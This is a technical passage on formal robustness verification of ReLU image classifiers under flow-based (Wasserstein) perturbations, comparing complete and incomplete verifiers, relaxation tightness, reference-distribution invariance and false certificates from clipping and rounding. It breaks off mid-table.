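Most leading complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If that bound is not positive, they split the problem into the two linear cases of one ReLU, which usually tightens the bounds. They continue until they have proved every case or found a counterexample. Rewriting a network for flows adds no ReLUs, so the maximum number of cases stays the same. However, each bound must cover a region with 1,512 dimensions instead of 784.

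Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is another complete approach. It describes the network with linear constraints and a 0/1 variable for each undecided ReLU. The polytope is easy to include because it adds linear inequalities but no further 0/1 variables. A MILP solver could also minimise the distance to a differently classified image without bisection. The difficulty is still the number of ReLUs.

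The exactness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but most tools compute with rounded numbers. This particularly affects the pixel constraints. If a tool let every MNIST pixel fall to −0.0001, the negative pixels could total almost −0.08 in an image whose total brightness is one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input.

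### What complete verification costs now

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, which had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. The top three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, all use branch and bound. The largest network in the benchmarks has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only one pixel. The two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their benchmark allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255.

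In one benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, 2,994 of 60,000 tasks timed out, or about 5% overall and 14% for one of the networks. The unfinished tasks alone took about 35 days of running time. Finding an exact radius by bisection takes several such tasks per image, and ten tasks at this limit could take almost three hours.

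Analysts can save time by running fast verifiers first. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, start with the fastest verifier and use a slower one only on inputs that are still uncertified. This is valid because a single proof from any sound verifier is enough to certify an input. In their opening MNIST example, the slower verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of inputs, while the cascade took 72 minutes and certified 36%.

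In theory, a tighter verifier should certify every input that a looser one does, so adding a looser one should save time without certifying more inputs. Maleki and colleagues' cascade did certify more inputs, which they explain partly by the slower solver's failure to converge on some of them. Both of their verifiers are incomplete, so the cascade is too. Their upper limit on the share of robust inputs was 48%. In the flow domain, a complete cascade could start with an incomplete verifier on the plain ball, then add the pixel constraints, and finally run a complete verifier on the polytope.

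Another approach is to verify several inputs together. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, which groups inputs that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It analyses the ball around each input separately up to an intermediate layer, then uses MILP to verify the rest of the network for the whole group. Merging the balls at the input would add too many unrelated images, since even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel. If the group fails verification, the solver identifies one suspect ball, which BaVerLy examines separately while it continues with the others.

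The method remains complete and was on average 2.3 times faster than verifying inputs one by one. In the best case, it cut the time from 24 hours to six. This speeds up certifying a whole test set, but the worst case is still exponential. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tested the method on L∞ balls. Using it for W1 would require analyzing the first layers over the polytope instead.

### Which regions the tools accept

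Most verifiers take L∞ balls, according to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, although some accept other Lp balls. FROWN accepts L1 balls, so it can run the plain version of the flow method as published. A complete verifier for another kind of region may need new algorithms. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers images in which at most a given number of pixels change. An existing formula minimises a linear function over this whole region, but its bounds were too loose for larger numbers of pixels, so Deng and colleagues split the region into smaller ones and derived a new formula for those. With limits of three to six pixels, their verifier proved robustness in 2,799 of the 3,189 cases with no known adversarial example.

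VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language for stating properties, only recently added support for general polytopes. Its first version could not express linear constraints that relate several inputs. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, and Ladner and colleagues list linear constraints among the reasons for developing it. Every regular benchmark in 2026 was available in the new version, but the tools used the old one when the new one contained constructs they didn't support. A tool that reads VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore may not accept the polytope.

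Some tools already have suitable methods. PyRAT's developers say they extended it to handle relations between inputs. The tools nnenum, NNV and n2v use star sets, which are affine images of polytopes, so in principle they could start from the polytope of feasible flows.

There is also a workaround for tools that accept only a separate range for each input. The LinearizeNN benchmark in the competition passes the inputs through to the output layer, where VNN-LIB 1.0 can constrain them. For flows, we could split each coordinate's change into two non-negative amounts, one for each direction, and let each range from 0 to ε. The network would output the total movement and all the pixel values along with its usual scores. A counterexample would have a total movement of at most ε, no negative pixels and a different decision.

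This describes the polytope exactly, so a complete verifier would still find the exact radius. But the ranges alone allow a total movement of up to 3,024ε in an MNIST image, so a tool that computes its first bounds from them would start with very loose bounds and might have to split an enormous number of cases before it could prove anything.

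## Why loose bounds depend on how the network is written down

In the experiment by Wegel and colleagues, an image's certified radius could differ between reference distributions even though the network's decisions on images stayed the same. An incomplete verifier can in principle produce such differences because it computes its bounds from the network's weights and biases, and different weights and biases can describe the same function. In the example below, adding two neurons that cancel each other out halves a certified radius.

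### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a range of possible values for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before it. If x lies between −r and r, then 1 − 2x lies between 1 − 2r and 1 + 2r. ReLU is a nondecreasing function, so it turns a range from l to u into a range from relu(l) to relu(u).

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) writes each range as a centre μ and a half-width ρ. A layer with weights W and bias b maps these to new centres Wμ + b and new half-widths |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Computing the ranges this way takes little more work than running the network twice.

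The ranges don't record how neurons depend on each other. The expression x − x is always zero, but subtracting the range [−r, r] from itself gives [−2r, 2r].

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs that chooses class A whenever this margin is positive:

g(x) = 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x)

One of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other equals |x|, so g(x) = 1 − |x|. At x = 0 the exact radius is 1. On the range from −r to r, each ReLU lies between 0 and r, so the interval bound on the margin is 1 − 2r, which is positive only for r below 1/2. The bound allows both ReLUs to equal r, which would require x to be both r and −r.

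With many inputs, the shape of the ball matters too. Melis and colleagues start from an L∞ ball, where each input has its own range. Giving each coordinate in an L1 ball of flows its own range would allow every coordinate to change by ε at once. A verifier can avoid this by bounding the first layer over the L1 ball itself and using intervals only for later layers.

### One line above and one below each ReLU

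Linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Let z be a ReLU's pre-activation, the weighted sum that enters it, and suppose z lies between l and u. The output is always zero if u is at most zero, and always z if l is at least zero, so neither case needs approximation.

If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

- The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range.
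- The lower line is sz, where the slope s can be any number from 0 to 1.

If z ranges from l = −1 to u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which equals 0.75 at z = 0, where the ReLU is zero. A lower line with slope 0 is exact for negative z but 3 too low at z = 3, while a line with slope 1 is exact for positive z but 1 too low at z = −1. No lower line is best over the whole range. Verifiers typically set the slope to 0 or 1 depending on l and u, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023).

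### From the lines to a radius

Lyu and colleagues describe how CROWN, a verifier from 2018, combines these lines into a bound on the margin:

1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. It replaces each ReLU with a line, using the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result never exceeds the margin.
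3. It writes each pre-activation in terms of the previous layer's outputs, collects the terms, and repeats the second step until only the network's inputs remain.
4. It minimises the resulting linear function over the ball.

The last step has a closed form. If the linear function is w·x + c and the ball contains all inputs within Lp distance ε of x₀, the minimum is

w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

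The norm ‖w‖q is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. For an L1 ball, it is the largest absolute weight, as in the earlier formula for flows. For an L2 ball, it is the Euclidean length of w, and for an L∞ ball, the sum of the absolute weights.

For g, both ReLUs have negative weights, so the bound uses only their upper lines, (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. The x terms cancel, so the lines sum to r and the bound is 1 − r. Linear relaxation therefore certifies every radius below 1, which is the exact radius and twice what intervals gave.

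To draw the lines, CROWN needs l and u for every pre-activation. It computes them with the same procedure, treating each neuron in turn as the output. The first hidden layer's ranges are exact because no ReLU comes before them. In later layers, looseness from the earlier ranges carries over, and a wider range leaves a larger gap between the two lines.

All these ranges depend on ε, so the verifier has to start again for each radius it tries in its binary search.

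### Adding two neurons that cancel

Now add relu(x) to g and subtract it again:

h(x) = 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x) + relu(x) − relu(x)

The function is unchanged, but the network now has four hidden neurons, and the verifier bounds the two new ones separately.

Interval arithmetic takes the lowest value of the added copy, 0, and the highest value of the subtracted copy, r. The bound therefore falls from 1 − 2r to 1 − 3r, and the certified radius falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

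Linear relaxation uses the lower line sx for the added copy and the upper line (x + r)/2 for the subtracted one. Together with the earlier bound of 1 − r, this gives

1 − r + sx − (x + r)/2 = 1 − 3r/2 + (s − 1/2)x

Its lowest value between −r and r is 1 − 3r/2 − |s − 1/2|r. With a slope of 0 or 1, this is 1 − 2r, so the certified radius is 1/2. The best slope is 1/2, which removes the last term and gives a radius of 2/3.

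| Method | Radius for g | Radius for h |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0 or 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Linear relaxation, best lower slope | 1 | 2/3 |
| Complete verifier | 1 | 1 |

A complete verifier can split the problem at x = 0. For positive x, every copy of relu(x) equals x and relu(−x) is zero, so h(x) = 1 − x. For negative x, h(x) = 1 + x. Both are positive whenever |x| is below 1, so the extra neurons don't change the answer.

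A modelling choice can affect a sound bound in this way. Every radius in the table is a valid certificate for both networks, since they compute the same function. A program could find and merge the identical neurons in h, but the dependence between neurons in a trained network is rarely so obvious.

Rewriting a network can change its bounds without adding neurons. Baader and colleagues point out that relu(x) equals x + relu(−x), and that this substitution has the same effect on the linear bounds as swapping the lower slopes 0 and 1. For example, the margin 1 + relu(x) is positive everywhere. With a lower slope of 0, its lower bound is 1 and the verifier certifies every radius. If we write the same margin as 1 + x + relu(−x) and use the same slope, the lower bound is 1 + x and the verifier certifies only radii below 1.

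With a lower slope of 1, the two results swap. The original form then has a certified radius of 1, although intervals certify it at every radius. So linear relaxation can do worse than intervals when the slope is badly chosen.

### What FROWN adds to CROWN

CROWN chooses one pair of lines for each ReLU and uses that pair for every later neuron it bounds. Lyu and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, its closed-form bound is the optimum of the corresponding linear program, so a linear programming solver using the same lines would take longer to reach the same bound.

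FROWN drops the restriction and searches for slopes separately for each neuron it bounds. Suppose two later neurons compute 1 + relu(x) and 1 + relu(x) − x. The best lower slope is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which makes both lower bounds equal 1. With a shared slope of 1/2, each bound is only 1 − r/2.

With more than two layers the problem is generally non-convex, so gradient descent may not find the best slopes. The certificate is still valid, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a line below the ReLU.

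The average certified L1 radii in Lyu and colleagues' experiments show a larger gain for deeper networks:

| Network with ReLUs | CROWN | FROWN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 20 | 3.80 | 4.08 | 7% |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 2.39 | 3.11 | 30% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 3.89 | 4.23 | 9% |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 100 | 3.55 | 3.99 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 2,048 | 7.55 | 7.60 | 0.7% |
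| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 4.60 | 4.72 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers of 2,048 | 4.23 | 4.94 | 17% |

A likely reason is that tighter ranges in one layer also tighten the lines in the next, so the improvements accumulate. However, on the CIFAR-10 networks, Lyu and colleagues optimised the slopes for groups of neurons to save time, and the average L2 radius fell by 0.6% for the six-layer network.

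Their slower linear programming method uses the lower lines 0 and z together. On the MNIST network with 20 layers, it certified an average L1 radius of 3.17, just above FROWN's 3.11, but it took 1,301 seconds per image, while FROWN took 36. FROWN's search over slopes had therefore recovered most of what the second lower line could add.

These results are from 2019. α,β-CROWN also optimises the linear bounds in its branch and bound (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*).

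### Which functions have an encoding with exact bounds

The loss in h disappears when we remove the redundant neurons. Baader and colleagues ask when such a repair is possible, that is, which functions some finite ReLU network can compute with precise bounds. They call a network's bounds precise if, on every box of inputs, the computed minimum and maximum equal the true ones.

Their strongest method for single neurons is the triangle relaxation, which uses both lower lines and the upper line together. They compare it with multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several neurons in a layer jointly. For continuous, piecewise linear functions of one input, these are the results:

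| Function | Intervals | Fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convex | Not always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any | Not always | Open in 2023 | Open in 2023 | Yes |

The construction for monotone functions builds a rising function by adding steps, each of which climbs from zero to some height β and then stays there. Two ReLUs in sequence form a step. The inner one replaces values below zero with zero, and the outer one caps values at β. On any interval, every step is lowest at the left end and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' ranges gives the exact range of their sum.

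This doesn't work for |x|, which falls and then rises. Baader and colleagues cite a proof by Mirman and colleagues that no ReLU network computes |x| with precise interval bounds. Since g is 1 − |x|, no rewriting of g can make its interval bounds precise on every interval.

However, another cited result shows that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds within ε of the true minimum and maximum. For g and an error of 0.01, such a network has an interval lower bound of at least 1 − r − 0.01, which certifies every radius r below 0.99. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

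A tighter relaxation is also precise for more encodings of the same function. At each bend of a convex function, we can use a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right and adjust the linear part to compensate. Ten bends give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 encodings, and the triangle relaxation is precise for all of them. If the function has a flat section, a relaxation whose lower slope is always 0 is precise only for the encoding whose ReLUs all open away from that section.

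With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail even on a very simple function. The larger of x and y is

max(x, y) = y + relu(x − y)

Suppose a network computes max(x, y) as ReLU(x − y) + y, with x and y both between 0 and 1. The largest possible value of max(x, y) is 1. The pre-activation x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on max(x, y), which reaches 3/2 when both inputs are 1. For a margin of 1.2 − max(x, y), the true minimum is therefore 0.2, but the triangle bound is −0.3.

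Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max avoids this problem on every box. In any such network, they find a small region around a point on the line x = y where every ReLU either stays in one of its two cases or switches exactly on that line. There they can replace the network with a single ReLU and a linear part without loosening the triangle bounds. Only one network of this form computes max, and its bounds are loose. Bounding neurons one at a time therefore causes some looseness that a better encoding can't remove.

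### Relaxations that relate neurons to each other

Bounding all four hidden neurons of h jointly would recover the exact radius of 1, because every allowed combination of values would be an average of combinations that really occur. But large layers have too many neurons for this, so practical methods relate only some of them or use weaker conditions.

A ReLU's output z and pre-activation s satisfy z(z − s) = 0, because z is either zero or equal to s. The semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation replaces each product of two inputs or outputs with a variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite. Every matrix of actual products meets this requirement, so the bound is sound, but other matrices meet it too, so the bound can be loose. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, the matrix has 1,285 rows and columns.

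The second-order cone method (SOCP) of Maleki, Sadig and colleagues keeps at most 32 products of neuron pairs per hidden layer in its standard setting, favoring neurons with wide pre-activation ranges and a strong influence on the margin. For each chosen pair i and j, it requires X_ij² ≤ X_ii X_jj, where X_ij is the variable for the product of neurons i and j. With the same variable ranges, the resulting bound is never looser than the linear programming bound it extends.

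On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1, linear programming certified 12.31% of images, SOCP 52.31% and SDP 86.15%. An attack failed on 90%, so at most 90% could be robust. SOCP took 0.31 minutes per image, and SDP took 329. Trying faster methods first for each rival class reduced the time to 45 minutes, with the same 86.15% certified.

Even so, neither SDP nor SOCP improves the radius of 2/3 for h. At x = 0, both relaxations still allow one copy of relu(x) to be zero while another is r/2. A tighter relaxation usually reduces the effect of how a network is written, but only a complete verifier is guaranteed to remove it.

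### Networks trained for one relaxation and checked with another

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to improve a verifier's bound on the margin, not just the margin itself. This favours weights for which that verifier's relaxation is tight, but another relaxation may be loose on the same weights.

Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, whose paper on verifier cascades appeared earlier, measured this on two MNIST networks with the same architecture. One had SDP-based training and the other had training based on linear programming. Again, each pixel could change by up to 0.1:

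| Training | Certified by linear programming | Certified by SDP | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-based | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Linear programming | 82% | 88% | 88% |

The SDP verifier certifies the same share of inputs for both networks, but the SDP-trained network looks only a little over half as robust as the other when judged by linear programming alone. Linear programming fails to certify at least 46% of all inputs that are robust for the SDP-trained network, compared with 6% for the other. A ranking of networks by their certificates can therefore partly reflect how well each network suits the verifier.

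The size of this effect is uncertain. For networks with the same description at the same radius, the SOCP comparison has 12.31% and this table has 42%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In both papers, though, linear programming certifies far fewer inputs than SDP for the SDP-trained network.

The details of a single relaxation can matter just as much. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues removed three constraints from their SDP verifier, including the requirement that a ReLU's output is never negative. The share of inputs it certified for the SDP-trained network fell from 88% to 42%. Restoring only the non-negativity constraint raised the share back to 88%, and the verifier ran in less than half the time of the full version.

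The mismatch is much smaller when both verifiers are tight. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues ran SOCP and α,β-CROWN on networks from four certified training methods. Wherever both finished, their results differed by less than three percentage points. α,β-CROWN is complete, meaning it can decide every property given enough time, but the limit of 120 seconds per property didn't always allow that. At a radius larger than the one used in training, it ran out of memory on two MNIST networks. SOCP finished on them but certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of images, while attacks failed on about a third of the images.

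Training with one relaxation and verifying with another is also common practice. De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that certified training usually uses intervals, while complete verifiers use tighter bounds. Networks trained with tighter bounds have consistently performed worse. To explain this, Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise.

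Melis and colleagues' own method combines interval bounds with a second network, the teacher, trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.1, a strong set of attacks failed against the teacher on 98.97% of images, but α,β-CROWN couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For the network trained with interval bounds, the attacks failed on 98.55% of images and α,β-CROWN certified 98.53%, leaving about two images in 10,000 undecided.

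On harder tasks, this kind of training reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the teacher correctly classified 73.55% of unaltered images, while the certifiable network classified only 53.69% correctly. The verifier certified 35.84% of images for the certifiable network but, as on MNIST, none of the first ten for the teacher.

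## Why the reference distribution cancels out of the bounds

In exact arithmetic, CROWN returns the same radius for every reference distribution, and FROWN does too if its search starts from the same slopes. This follows from the formulas of Wegel and colleagues, although they don't give the derivation below. The differences between references in their experiment must therefore have another cause. They ran the experiment because it is "not obvious that the choice of R has no influence" on an incomplete method. Their caution is reasonable, because an incomplete verifier can return different radii for two networks that compute the same function.

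### The first layer

The choice of R affects two of the verifier's inputs, the bias VR + b of the rewritten first layer and the flow δμ at the centre of the ball. The weights VA stay the same.

Every flow in the ball has the form δμ + η, where the L1 norm of η is at most ε. For such a flow, the first layer computes

VA(δμ + η) + VR + b = V(R + Aδμ) + b + VAη = (Vμ + b) + VAη

The last step uses R + Aδμ = μ, which defines δμ as a flow of μ, and the result doesn't contain R.

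The three-pixel network with margin g(x) = 2x₁ + x₃ − 0.2 shows this in numbers. Its weights on the two flow coordinates are −2 and 1 for every reference, and μ is again (0.2, 0.5, 0.3):

| Reference R | Flow of μ | Bias | Weights times flow | Margin at μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.3) | 1.8 | −1.3 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−0.2, −0.7) | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | about (0.133, −0.033) | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

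The range of a first-layer pre-activation over the ball depends only on ε, the pre-activation's value at the centre and its weights. The value at the centre is the corresponding entry of Vμ + b, and the weights come from VA. Both are the same for every R, so the range is too.

### The later layers

CROWN chooses its lines from these ranges by a fixed rule, so equal ranges lead to equal lines.

For a neuron in the second layer, these lines give a linear lower bound p·z + q in terms of the first-layer pre-activations z. The numbers in p and q depend only on the lines and on the second layer's weights and biases, which R doesn't affect. Inserting z = (Vμ + b) + VAη and minimising over the ball gives

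p·(Vμ + b) + q − ε × largest absolute entry of pVA

This lower bound and the upper bound are the same for every R. The second layer's ranges, and therefore its lines, don't depend on R either, and the same argument applies to each following layer up to the margin. Since R doesn't change the bound on the margin at any ε, the binary search ends at the same certified radius for every R.

The cancellation doesn't require the bound to be tight. Take a network with a single ReLU and the margin 0.05 + relu(x₂ − x₁ − 0.2). At μ the pre-activation is 0.1, and its weights on the flow coordinates are 2 and −1, so for ε = 0.1 it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the verifier uses a lower line with slope 1. The bound then has these values:

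- With R = (1, 0, 0), the linear lower bound is 2δ₁ − δ₂ − 1.15. It equals 0.15 at the flow (0.8, 0.3) and falls by at most 0.2 over the ball, to −0.05.
- With R = (0, 0, 1), it is 2δ₁ − δ₂ − 0.15. It equals 0.15 at the flow (−0.2, −0.7) and also falls to −0.05.

The true minimum is 0.05, so the verifier fails to certify a robust image, and it misses by the same amount with both references.

The contribution of R cancels inside an affine layer, before the first ReLU, and CROWN handles affine layers exactly. In the earlier network h, the two added copies of relu(x) cancelled only after the verifier had bounded each separately.

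For every R, FROWN optimizes the same function of the slopes over the same permitted slopes. Its result can depend on the starting slopes, but from the same start it takes the same steps for every R. A fair comparison must also keep everything else fixed, including the test images and rival classes, which the script released by Lyu and colleagues draws at random.

R still cancels when the pixel constraints are added. For the flow δμ + η, the condition R + A(δμ + η) ≥ 0 becomes μ + Aη ≥ 0, so a method based on linear programming solves the same problem for every reference. Keeping the best radius from several references therefore can't improve any of the seven combinations that Wegel and colleagues list. Without that option, only four combinations remain: the plain ball or the polytope, each with a complete or an incomplete verifier.

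### The formula for linear classifiers

The paper already contains a special case of this result. For a linear classifier with weights W and bias b, Wegel and colleagues give the certified radius on the plain ball as a minimum of fractions, one for each rival class t and flow coordinate j. If y is the network's decision, each fraction is the absolute value of

[(WR + b)ₜ − (WR + b)ᵧ + ((WA)ₜ − (WA)ᵧ)δμ] / ((WA)ᵧ − (WA)ₜ)ⱼ

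R appears twice in the numerator, once directly and once through δμ. Collecting the terms for each class turns the numerator into

(W(R + Aδμ) + b)ₜ − (W(R + Aδμ) + b)ᵧ = (Wμ + b)ₜ − (Wμ + b)ᵧ

This is the rival's score for μ minus the chosen class's score. The denominator never contained R. For g, the formula gives 0.5/2 = 0.25 for each of the three references in the table. A linear classifier has no ReLUs, so this formula alone can't show what happens with a linear relaxation.

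### A change of origin

We can also see the result by comparing two references directly. Let s be a flow that turns R into another reference R′. Applying a flow δ to R′ gives the same array as applying δ + s to R. The two rewritten networks therefore differ only by a shift of s in their inputs, and the flows of μ shift by −s. For example, the flow (1, 1) turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1). Subtracting it from (0.8, 0.3) gives (−0.2, −0.7), as in the table.

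In two dimensions, the program that constructs the flows may also add a circulation for one reference but not for another. This makes no difference, because A maps every circulation to zero.

The simplest choice is R = μ. The flow of μ is then zero in every coordinate, so there is no transport problem to solve. The first-layer bias becomes Vμ + b, which must be recomputed for each image, but this takes only one matrix-vector multiplication. Wegel and colleagues use one reference for the whole data set, but their theorem applies to one image at a time and allows any R.

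### Tools that treat flows as pixels

The cancellation fails if a tool treats particular flow values specially. Image programs often assume that each input lies between 0 and 1. For example, the attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) clips every altered image to the permitted pixel range. Clipping makes sense for pixels, but flow coordinates can be negative.

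Suppose a verifier for g considers only flows whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. With R = (1, 0, 0), the margin is 1.8 − 2δ₁ + δ₂, and the flow of μ is (0.8, 0.3). Raising δ₁ to 1 lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, and lowering δ₂ by 0.1 then brings the margin to zero. The certified radius is therefore 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the plain ball, and in this example it is exact. Brightness can only move right from (1, 0, 0), so every real image has flow coordinates between 0 and 1, and the restriction removes only infeasible flows.

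With R = (0.75, 0, 0.25), the flow of μ is (0.55, 0.05), and the margin is 1.55 − 2δ₁ + δ₂. Raising δ₁ by 0.25, to 0.8, brings the margin to zero before δ₁ reaches its limit of 1, so the verifier certifies a radius of 0.25. The two references now give different radii for the same image and network, although both are valid.

If the verifier also requires non-negative pixels, the second reference gives a false result. The left pixel is 0.75 − δ₁, so δ₁ can't exceed 0.75, while clipping keeps δ₂ at or above zero. The lowest margin is then 1.55 − 1.5 = 0.05, so the verifier certifies every radius. But the margin is zero at the image (0, 0.8, 0.2), which is 0.30 from μ. Clipping excludes this image because its flow is (0.75, −0.05). An analyst who keeps the largest radius over several references would choose this false certificate over the correct one.

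Clipping can also cause false certificates on the plain ball. For a network with margin x₃ − 0.2, the exact radius at μ is 0.1. With R = (0.75, 0, 0.25), clipping excludes all images whose right pixel is below 0.25, so the margin never falls below 0.05 and the verifier again certifies every radius.

With R = (0, 0, 1), the flow of μ is outside the permitted range. A ball around that flow with a radius below 0.9 contains no permitted flow, so a verifier may declare an empty set robust. Setting R = μ doesn't help, because clipping would exclude every negative change. Turning clipping off or replacing it with the pixel constraints fixes this. Lyu and colleagues use a closed-form bound that covers the whole L1 ball, so clipping is not part of FROWN's published method.

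### Rounding errors

Rounding can also break the cancellation, since the derivation assumes exact arithmetic. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. The program adds different numbers to reach Vμ + b for each reference, so the results can differ slightly.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a standard model of rounding error. Under this model, the error in a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For an MNIST image, n is 1,512. If the flow comes from an optimal transport plan, its absolute values add up to W1(R, μ), which is at most 54 steps on a 28 × 28 grid. The worst-case error in a first-layer pre-activation is therefore about 0.005 times the unit's largest weight,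 which is as much as changing the flow by 0.005 could cause. In 64-bit arithmetic, the factor is about 10⁻¹¹ instead of 0.005. Actual errors are usually much smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel.

Even small errors can make a certificate false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about a pretrained network. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

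Jin and colleagues attacked unaltered test images instead. They moved each MNIST image towards another class in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the network's decision changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify the image at exactly that distance. A sound verifier should certify none of these images. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a very small network that distinguishes zeros from ones. A mixed-integer programming verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for an ordinary network with 100 hidden units.

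These tests also rounded when computing the distance, so some of the adversarial examples may lie just outside the certified radius. Jin and colleagues checked this for linear classifiers on MNIST. With ordinary distance calculations, their attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of images. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, the attack succeeded on at most 0.16%. In one of the first group's examples, the certified radius and the attack distance were both about 333.6 and differed only in the 13th decimal place.

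Murray's results suggest that rounding rarely matters for networks trained in the usual way. He tested a certifier that uses exact fractions to bound how fast the margin can change as the input moves, while the networks themselves ran in 32-bit arithmetic. On networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, he found false certificates only for specially constructed inputs, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He also searched for false certificates for test images at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3 and found none.

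Murray then modified the MNIST network in a way that resembles a change of reference. He added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The certifier still declared 9,549 test images robust, but Murray found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

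A reference distribution can't add such a large bias to an ordinary network. The entries of R are non-negative and sum to one, so each entry of VR is a weighted average of one unit's pixel weights and can't exceed the largest of them.

Subtracting a small safety margin from each radius isn't a sound correction, because the size of the error depends on the network and the input. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with extreme values whose radius was wrong by about 1,000. They propose interval arithmetic that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With it, their attack on random linear classifiers no longer succeeded.

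This guarantees bounds on the exact result, but a deployed network may add its numbers in a different order and so round differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built MNIST networks that detect such differences and then change their predictions. On one graphics processor, one network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the hidden behaviours. One of these two never appeared in any environment they ran, although another order of addition could trigger it.

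For flows, the deployed network takes pixels while the verifier analyses the rewritten network, so the two calculations differ from the first layer on. Accounting for this difference would make the certificate depend on R. Murray's method subtracts an allowance for rounding errors from the margin, and the allowance grows with the length of the input vector. The three flows in the table have Euclidean lengths of 0.85, 0.73 and 0.14, and the length is zero when R = μ, so the allowance would vary between references. It would cover only the rewritten network, and the analyst would still have to bound the difference between the rewritten and deployed networks.

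### A flow that misses the image

The cancellation also requires R + Aδμ to equal μ. If a transport program stops early or its code has a bug, the flow may produce a slightly different image μ̂, and the certificate covers a ball around μ̂ instead of μ. The error can vary with R because each reference requires a different transport calculation.

A small error is easy to correct. If the certified radius around μ̂ is 0.25 and W1(μ, μ̂) is 0.01, the triangle inequality gives a valid radius of 0.24 around μ.

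A mistake in the matrix A can do more damage. Suppose its second column lacks the −1 for the middle pixel, so that brightness arrives at the right pixel without leaving the middle one. Take the earlier network whose score is the middle pixel minus the left one. Its score for μ is 0.3 and its exact radius is 0.15. With the faulty matrix, its weights on the flow coordinates become 2 and 0, and the results depend on the reference:

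| Reference R | Array produced from the flow of μ | Score | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.30 |
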